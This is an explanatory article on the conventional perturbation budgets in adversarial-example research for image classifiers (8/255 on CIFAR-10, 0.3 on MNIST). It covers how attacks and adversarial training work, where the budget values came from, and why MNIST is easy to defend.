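# Conventional perturbation budgets for adversarial examples: 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on MNIST and the rest

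## What does a budget of 8/255 allow an attacker to do?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a small, deliberate change to a picture can make such a network give a wrong answer, even when a person notices no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Tests of a defence against such changes must limit their size, because an attacker without limits could swap in a different picture. The largest change the attacker may make, on a stated measure, is called the perturbation budget, or ε (epsilon). Most published work uses one of a few fixed budgets, and the best known is 8/255.

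### Pixels, norms and robust accuracy

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, and a colour image as three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. Each value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A classifier takes these values as a list, x, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

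Let δ be the list of changes that an attacker makes, one for each value, so that the altered image is x + δ. A norm turns that list into a single size. Three are in common use:

- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.
- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images.
- L1 norm: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, the sum of all the changes.

A budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in its own direction. The result must still be a valid image, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes this condition in its definition of the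 attack. Counting only whole levels, each value at least 8 levels from both 0 and 255 has 17 options, and a CIFAR-10 image has roughly 10^3780 permitted versions.

An L2 or L1 budget lets the attacker make a larger change to one value by making smaller changes to others. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to move one value by half the full range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 levels each. An L1 budget of 12 allows the attacker to move twelve values from 0 to 1, or every value by about one level.

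A change of 8 levels is probably hard to see. In the sample CIFAR-10 pictures in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a change of 16 levels is barely detectable, and at 30 levels the class becomes hard to recognise. Those are judgements by eye on a few pictures, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) similarly treats a budget of 0.125, about 32 levels, as large enough to change what a CIFAR-10 image really shows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, leaving a classifier nothing to tell the classes apart.

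Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is stricter, since an image counts only if the classifier gets it right under every change within the budget. For n test images xᵢ with true classes yᵢ, and a classifier whose output is f(x),

RA(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every permitted δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. It can only stay level or fall as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

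Computing exact robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of that name, notes that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that survive. A successful attack proves that an image fails the test, but an image that survives may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack, so the published number is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified methods prove that no change to a given image within the budget alters the output, which gives a lower bound, often a very loose one.

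*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. So the model misclassifies about 6 images in 100 without an attack, and attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 levels make it misclassify about 18 more.

### Attacks, and training against them

Most attacks use the network's own gradients. During training, a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on image x with true class y. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel value the direction that makes the loss larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

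x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

With a budget of 8/255, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes a pixel value of 120 to either 112 or 128. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the damage from such small changes to the way they add up. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about 96m, the same shift as moving 96 inputs of average weight from black to full brightness, although no single value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Mądry and colleagues had an undefended network for handwritten digits whose accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM with a larger budget of 0.3.

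Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π resets any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels from a random starting point. Suppose our pixel of 120 starts at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. It goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128, and there it stays. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a loss surface that curves, which FGSM cannot.

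Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. It looks for parameters that keep the loss low on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then updates θ on the resulting images. An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and FGSM images equally, and it cut one digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% at a budget of 0.25. The min-max form is still the basis of the strongest defences. Because ε appears in the training objective as well as in the test, whoever trains such a network has to pick a budget before starting.

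The classifier must withstand every change *within* the budget, not only changes of exactly that size. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network trained with FGSM at a fixed 8/255 that had suffered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy under FGSM was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, because the network had fitted particular step sizes.

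The measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. At 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Three years later AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled to run without tuning, lowered their model's figure to 44.04%. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

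FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network. Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack are also white-box. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered image on another network and then tries it on the target. Transfer attacks are much weaker. Under the same seven-step PGD, the Mądry network's accuracy was 64.2% when the images came from a separately trained copy and 86.0% when they came from a network with ordinary training. A complete threat model therefore includes the norm, the budget and the attacker's access.

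### Why 8, 8/255 and 0.031 are nearly the same budget

Mądry and colleagues wrote the CIFAR-10 budget as ε = 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Most software divides pixel values by 255 first, which makes the budget 8/255, or about 0.0314. Some papers round this further. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the popular training method TRADES, uses 0.031, and *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) uses 0.03. On the 0-to-255 scale these are about 7.9 and 7.65, or roughly 1% and 4% below 8. The difference is probably too small to matter except when comparing defences that perform almost equally well. Croce and Hein listed models evaluated at 0.031 separately from those evaluated at 8/255, but *Auto-ART* (2026) still gives "0.031 (8/255)" as one quantity.

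The budget of 0.3 for MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, is more than nine times the CIFAR-10 budget. It looks smaller than an "8" because MNIST budgets are customarily given on a 0-to-1 scale. On the 0-to-255 scale, it is 76.5 levels.

Normalisation causes larger errors. Before passing an image to the network, many pipelines subtract the dataset's mean from each 0-to-1 value and divide by a standard deviation σ, which turns a change of ε into ε/σ. For CIFAR-10, *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists standard deviations of 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010 for the three colours, so 8/255 becomes roughly 0.156 on normalised data. Someone who forgets the conversion and applies 0.031 to normalised values is running an attack of about 1.6 levels, a fifth of the intended strength, and the defence will look far better than it is.

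The same decimal can stand for perturbations of different sizes, depending on the input scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 in their ImageNet demonstration and explained that it matched one level of an 8-bit image on that network's input scale. TRADES uses 0.007 as a step size on the 0-to-1 scale, where it is nearly two levels. Goodfellow and colleagues also used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the preprocessing only rescaled the values, 0.1 would be about 10 levels, whereas on the 0-to-1 scale it would be about 25.

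### The conventional values

Most of the literature uses MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST has greyscale digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its images vary in size, but networks commonly take them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. The table gives the budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.

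| Dataset | Values per image | L-infinity | L-infinity in levels | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 2 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 | 0.5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 | 0.5 | – |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 4 | 3 or 2 | 255 |

The L-infinity columns are the most settled. Exceptions are rare, though *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used 4/255 on CIFAR-10. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) already called an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 "relatively standard", yet *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, from the same year, used 1.0. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein tested at an L2 budget of 3 in their AutoAttack paper but chose 2, together with the L1 budget of 255, in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021). The L1 column is the least settled. *When Muon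 Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps to 12 on CIFAR-10, while *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses budgets from 2 to 12 there and from 10 to 255 on ImageNet.

A robust accuracy can be interpreted only alongside its norm and budget. Under AutoAttack, the classifier JEM-10 had a robust accuracy of 47.97% at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. Changing the norm can matter even more. A CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein used as a starting point, adversarially trained for the L-infinity norm, had a robust accuracy of 48.1% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 59.8% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 7.7% at an L1 budget of 12.

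The budget therefore greatly affects whether a defence looks strong or useless. Croce and colleagues took the RobustBench budgets from earlier papers and stated the condition behind them, that no change within the budget should alter the true class of the image. On CIFAR-10 this rules out a budget of 30 levels, but judging by the images, 4, 8 and 12 all seem to meet the condition, so it doesn't explain why 8 became the convention.

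## Where did 0.3 and 8/255 come from?

Both budgets became standard through a 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues, who trained one network at 0.3 on MNIST and another at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and invited other researchers to attack them at the same budgets. They did not derive either value. A 2016 attack had already used 0.3 on MNIST, and a 2014 footnote gives a rough reason for budgets of that size, but there is much less precedent or justification for the CIFAR-10 budget.

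### One level, 0.25 and 0.1

An 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier has no good reason to react to them. In the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned from this that where the classes are well separated, a classifier should give x and x + δ the same label as long as ‖δ‖∞ < ε, with ε small enough for the sensor or the storage format to discard the change.

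Limiting the perturbation to one 8-bit level, or 1/255, is a principled way to set a budget, but the budget is tiny. The CIFAR-10 convention is eight times as large, and the MNIST convention is more than 76 times as large. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary 8-bit file can't make any change smaller than one level.

Goodfellow and colleagues' ImageNet demonstration uses an ε of 0.007, which is at this limit of one level, but it covers a single picture and includes no error rate. They used much larger budgets for their measurements. The table gives their results under FGSM. A softmax classifier is a simple linear model, and a maxout network is a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

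| Data | ε | Classifier | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | Shallow softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | 0.25 | Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | Logistic regression | 99% | – |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | Convolutional maxout network | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images. For such a model, FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows, so the 99% is its exact worst-case error rate, which a weaker attack could have underestimated.

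Goodfellow and colleagues justified using a budget as large as 0.25 on MNIST in a footnote. A pixel can hold any value from 0 to 1, but the digits are nearly black and white, so each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink". From this they concluded that a classifier should cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, and they added that people read such images without difficulty. They presumably got 0.25 by centring that range on the pixel's original value, which allows a change of up to 0.25 in either direction.

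This is in effect the precision argument applied to a picture that stores about one bit per pixel. It sets an upper limit of 0.5 rather than a particular value, because a blank pixel at 0 and an inked pixel at 1 stay on their own sides of the midpoint under any smaller change. Rounding every pixel to black or white works so well as a defence on MNIST for the same reason. The footnote therefore supports 0.3 or 0.4 about as well as it supports 0.25.

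Goodfellow and colleagues also used 0.25 in training, partly to improve accuracy on clean images. They described it simply as a value that gave good results. Adding FGSM images to the training of a maxout network reduced its clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. Networks trained with random noise of the same size instead still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise.

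The CIFAR-10 value of 0.1 isn't comparable to 8/255, though it looks about three times as large, because the attack changed preprocessed values and not pixels. If the preprocessing only rescaled the pixels, 0.1 would be about 10 levels. But many pipelines of the period also "whitened" the images, replacing each value with a weighted combination of many pixels to remove the correlation between neighbours. If this one did, a limit of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any fixed number of levels. Either way, later researchers couldn't simply adopt the value as a CIFAR-10 pixel budget.

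### From 0.25 to 0.3

Papernot, Goodfellow, Jha and colleagues (2016) used 0.3 for their main results in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They wanted to show that an attacker could fool a classifier while seeing only the labels it returned.

Their main target was MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and the service trained a network of undisclosed design with an accuracy of 94.97%. The attack then went as follows:

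- They took 150 other digits, asked MetaMind for the labels, and trained a substitute network of their own on the answers.
- They shifted each digit in the direction in which the substitute's output changed most, asked MetaMind to label the new images as well, and retrained. They did this for six rounds.
- They ran FGSM on the substitute for all 10,000 MNIST test images and sent the altered images to MetaMind.

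At ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. The rate was 78.72% when the researchers built the substitute's training set from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They repeated the attack at 0.3 on MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries. The error rate was 96.19% for Amazon's classifier and 88.94% for Google's.

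Papernot and colleagues described the MetaMind perturbation as one that does not affect human recognition. They advised against going above 0.4, because the attack gains little there and people should not be able to tell the altered images from the originals. They gave no data from human readers. People can plausibly still read the digits at 0.3, which agrees with the 2014 footnote, but they would very likely notice the change, since FGSM at 0.3 turns much of a black background dark grey.

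They don't explain the step from 0.25 to 0.3. One possible motive is that transfer attacks on MNIST need large perturbations, which would give a team demonstrating such an attack a reason to go above 0.25. Against a network that the team trained locally, one version of the attack succeeded on 22.35% of images at 0.25 and on 85.22% at 0.5.

The figure 0.3 also did not yet stand for one amount of change. The same paper attacks a classifier for German traffic signs, using colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and again reports results at 0.3, with between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images fooling the target. But for the traffic signs, the team first divided the pixel values by their standard deviation. Values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 0.3 of a standard deviation is at most 0.15 of the pixel range, or 38 levels, which is half the change that 0.3 allows on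 MNIST.

Papernot and colleagues also trained MNIST networks on FGSM images, at two budgets. The network trained at 0.15 misclassified 38.54% of transferred images at 0.3 and 71.25% at 0.4. The network trained at 0.3 misclassified only 1.31% at 0.3 and 10.30% at 0.4. The team concluded that defending against sizeable changes was more promising than defending against infinitesimal ones. By 2016, one network already seemed almost immune at 0.3, although the team had attacked it only with the single-step FGSM.

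Other researchers used other values. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, used 0.25, citing Goodfellow and colleagues. At that budget, an undefended convolutional network classified 5.62% of FGSM images correctly, and their own network, which they had pushed towards extreme internal activations, classified 98.45% correctly. They wrote that ε should be small enough to be imperceptible to people and large enough for the network to misclassify. The second condition ties the budget to how weak networks are at the time rather than to what a good classifier ought to withstand. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is large enough for an attacker to make every image plain grey. Shaham and colleagues had tested only with FGSM, which didn't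 find that attack.

### Training at 0.3 and 8

Most earlier defences aimed to stop particular attacks. Mądry and colleagues instead first fixed the budget, the set of changes that a network should withstand, and then trained the network with the min-max objective. A small resulting loss guarantees that no change within the budget fools the network, whichever attack the adversary uses.

Mądry and colleagues said that the set of allowed perturbations should capture the perceptual similarity between images. They adopted the L-infinity norm from Goodfellow and colleagues as a natural choice and called richer notions of similarity an important direction for future work. But they used no perceptual measurement to set the size of the perturbations. They trained and evaluated at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and gave a total ε of 8 for CIFAR-10, without arguing for either value or citing earlier work for it.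 The appendices contain no derivation either.

The 0.3 budget probably carried over from earlier work, such as the already well-known paper by Papernot and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured perturbations in pixel levels, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had done for ImageNet the year before, and 8 is a convenient whole number on that scale. These explanations are guesses, and 6 or 10 would have fit the CIFAR-10 experiments in the paper just as well.

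Mądry and colleagues did show that adversarial training works at these budgets. Its success depended largely on whether PGD finds nearly the worst change within the budget, because a network trained only on weak attacks learns to resist only weak attacks. They checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The attacks ended at many different altered images, but the final loss values were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD.

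The MNIST network trained against 40 PGD steps of 0.01 each. The table shows its accuracy beside that of the CIFAR-10 network.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 random restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues called the MNIST network very robust at its budget. They described the CIFAR-10 result as significant but "still far from satisfactory".

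Network size made a large difference. On MNIST, the smallest network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD at 0.3 it gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks trained successfully. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%, and its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%.

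At a budget of 8/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images scored 95.1% under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of altered images that the network had learned to recognise those but not the ones PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues noted that at smaller budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find much the same images as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against at those budgets.

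A budget of 8 levels separated the training methods clearly. Under PGD attack, an ordinarily trained network classified 3.5% of images correctly, while a network of the same design trained with FGSM classified none correctly and one trained with PGD nearly half. At a much smaller budget the methods would have been harder to tell apart, and at a much larger one they would all have failed. This may well have helped 8 remain the convention, but Mądry and colleagues don't give it as a reason for choosing 8, and nearby values would presumably have separated the methods too.

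They also tested the finished networks at budgets other than the training one. Accuracy was equal or better at smaller budgets, but on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after 0.3. Papernot and colleagues had seen something similar. Direct FGSM attacks on their network trained at 0.3 succeeded on 0.91% of images at 0.3 and on 29.56% at 0.4. The training budget determines where the drop occurs, and 0.3 is not a natural limit of the task.

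This gave later researchers a practical reason to copy the numbers. A researcher with a new MNIST defence might want to compare it with the published network, which was trained at 0.3. At 0.4, that network's accuracy collapses for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the method. At 0.1, the network is at a disadvantage because training it to withstand larger changes than the test makes lowered its accuracy somewhat. The comparison is fair only at 0.3 unless the researcher retrains the older network, and adversarial training took a lot of computation in 2017.

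### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

The group opened two public contests for attackers alongside the paper. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) listed the first entries for the MNIST challenge on 28 June and followed with a CIFAR-10 version on 12 July (*cifar10 challenge*, 2017). They said they wanted to clarify the state of the art, and they hoped that people who proposed defences would adopt the same format.

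Each entrant altered all 10,000 test images and emailed them to the organisers. On MNIST each pixel could change by at most 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 by at most 8.0 on the 0-to-255 scale. The organisers checked these limits with a script, then reported how many of the altered images their network still classified correctly, with a lower number meaning a better attack.

At first the contests allowed only transfer attacks. The organisers published the training code, the network design and another network trained the same way, but kept the target's weights secret. They also posted a digital fingerprint of the secret weights file so that anyone could later confirm they had released the same network.

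On MNIST, the best of the organisers' initial attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 96.08%. Florian Tramèr reduced it to 94.36% a day later, and to 93.54% within a week by attacking three adversarially trained copies of the network. In September 2017, an entry called AdvGAN, which uses a neural network to generate perturbations, reached 92.76%. On CIFAR-10, nobody improved on the organisers' starting score of 63.39%.

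The organisers released the MNIST weights on 19 October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights on 10 December, and opened new leaderboards for white-box attacks. Full access gave attackers a far better chance, but the scores fell slowly. On MNIST, the opening entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, scored 89.62%. The best score was 88.79% in August 2018, 88.36% in August 2019 and 88.00% in August 2021, a fall of about 1.6 percentage points in almost four years. The organisers stopped accepting entries on 3 May 2022. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 47.04% at the opening to 44.71% in August 2018.

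Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, brought the CIFAR-10 figure down to 44.03% and also produced the MNIST entry at 88.36%. With the budget fixed, they improved how the attack searches for a wrong class it can reach. An ordinary PGD attack pushes the image towards whichever wrong class is currently closest. This can fail if that class is unreachable within the budget, even when another class is reachable in a different direction. Their attack, MultiTargeted, makes a separate attempt for each wrong class t, maximising z_t − z_y, the score of that class minus the score of the true class y. In a toy example with three classes and one input value, ordinary PGD with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds. Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on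 linear classifiers.

These small declines are good evidence that the original figures were close to the truth. Many teams with full access to the weights competed on a public ranking, and they still found little that PGD had missed. Few defences of the time had been tested as thoroughly.

The contests also tied the networks to their budgets. Leaderboard scores were meaningful only at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and entries that exceeded the limit were invalid. Anyone who wanted a recognised demonstration of a new attack therefore had to tune it and report results at those values.

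### The 2018 re-evaluation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, did the most to distinguish adversarial training from competing defenses. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof. The Mądry paper was one of them.

Seven of the others had a common weakness, which Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. The defence makes the gradient useless, so an attack such as PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten positions 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same and occasionally flips a digit, so the encoding has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues attacked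 it successfully by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

Other defences randomly changed the image or the network for every prediction. This makes any single gradient unreliable, so the team averaged the gradient over many random draws. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, needed only ten draws per step.

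They attacked each defence under the norm and budget for which it claimed security. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% |
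| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, L-infinity | 15% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005, L2 | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005, L2 | 55% |

The L2 budgets here use a per-pixel average scale, so they can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 convention of 0.5. The figures for thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and both ImageNet defences are for each defence alone, without the adversarial training its inventors had also proposed.

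Five of the six CIFAR-10 defences appear at 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded, a striking agreement less than a year after the Mądry paper first appeared. The sixth, cascade adversarial training, used about 4 levels. The table probably makes the agreement look tidier than it was, because Athalye and colleagues had to pick one budget for defences such as PixelDefend, whose inventors had reported results at several. They also tested random resizing on ImageNet at 8 levels, twice what later became usual there. No result at 0.3 appears, because they skipped MNIST whenever a defence also claimed to work on a larger dataset.

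PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classification, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack at 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%. They also reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already showed that the white-box figure of 80% was too high, because a transfer attack had reduced accuracy to 67% and a white-box attacker can do everything that a transfer attacker can.

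The claim for adversarial training held up, since the attacks succeeded on some images but on no more than Mądry and colleagues had said to expect. The claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was much weaker, with about 15% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues added two reservations about adversarial training: others had found it difficult at the scale of ImageNet, and training in the L-infinity norm gives only limited protection in other norms.

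They advised evaluators to raise the budget well beyond the claimed value and check that accuracy eventually falls to zero, since no classifier can stay accurate under unlimited changes to its input. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing and the result is not evidence that the defence works. They also asked for testable claims with a full threat model, and their example claim used an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

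The paper won a best paper award at ICML, another leading conference, according to a 2018 blog summary. After it, anyone proposing a defence for CIFAR-10 had one obvious result to beat. The weights and the attackers' scores were public, and all were for a budget of 8 levels. The TRADES method of 2019 had its own leaderboard at 0.031, on which Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 network to 53.07%.

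CleverHans, a library of ready-made attacks that many researchers used, helped spread the MNIST value. The 2018 revision of its manual, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), includes a sample sentence for reporting results, which uses FGSM with an ε of 0.3 as the attack.

By 2019 researchers rarely discussed the values of ε. Gowal and colleagues gave careful reasons for their choice of optimiser, loss function and step size, but introduced ε as "an a-priori defined constant".

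## Why did the MNIST budget turn out to be easy to defend?

An ordinary MNIST network misclassifies essentially every image when an attacker has a budget of 0.3. But most pixels in an MNIST image are black, white or close to it, and a change of 0.3 can't move a black pixel halfway to white. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white therefore removes most of the attacker's changes. Photographs contain every shade in between, so a defence can score well on MNIST with a trick that doesn't help on CIFAR-10.

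### The limit at 0.5

The grey-image attack limits how large a useful budget can be. At 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square. A classifier assigns that square a single label, so its robust accuracy on MNIST can't exceed about 11%, the share of test images that show the most common digit.

Mądry and colleagues attributed 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 to *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015). That is far above that ceiling, so the attack must have been weak, and the same is true of any high accuracy at a budget above 0.5. FGSM misses the grey square because it moves each pixel by the full 0.7. After clipping to the valid range, a black pixel ends at 0.7 or stays at 0, and a white one ends at 0.3 or stays at 1.

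The same limit holds for CIFAR-10, so it doesn't explain why the MNIST budget is nine times larger. But CIFAR-10 also has a tighter limit. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm. With a budget above 0.106, or 27 levels, an attacker could turn both images into the same picture halfway between them. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker could turn one into the other. The MNIST budget is therefore too large for CIFAR-10, although this limit allows more than 8 levels.

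The data also seem to matter more than the network design. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares LeNet, a fully connected network and ResNet50, each trained separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks were more robust at every stage of training examined, except that the two ResNet50 networks were equally robust after the first pass through the data.

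### Rounding every pixel

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed how little an attacker can do at 0.3 once a classifier rounds its inputs. The defence, called binarisation, sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. Here is what happens to four pixels under the most harmful change:

| Original value | Value after the attack | Rounded before | Rounded after |
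|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Only a pixel that starts between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the midpoint. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The attacker can therefore flip at most about 47 of the 784 pixels and has no effect on the rest.

Tramèr and colleagues rounded the inputs to a standard convolutional network trained without adversarial examples. Its error was at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative version of FGSM. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 10.7% under their strongest PGD attack. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed, but rounding the input, a one-line change, had apparently matched the best defence of the time.

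Rounding would also block most changes to a photograph. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, only about 6% would lie within 8 levels of the midpoint, similar to the share on MNIST. But rounding reduces a colour photograph to eight colours and destroys much of the detail a classifier needs, while it hardly alters a handwritten digit. Finer rounding keeps more detail but adds more boundaries that an attacker can push pixels across. Tramèr and colleagues said they knew of no similarly simple procedure for ImageNet.

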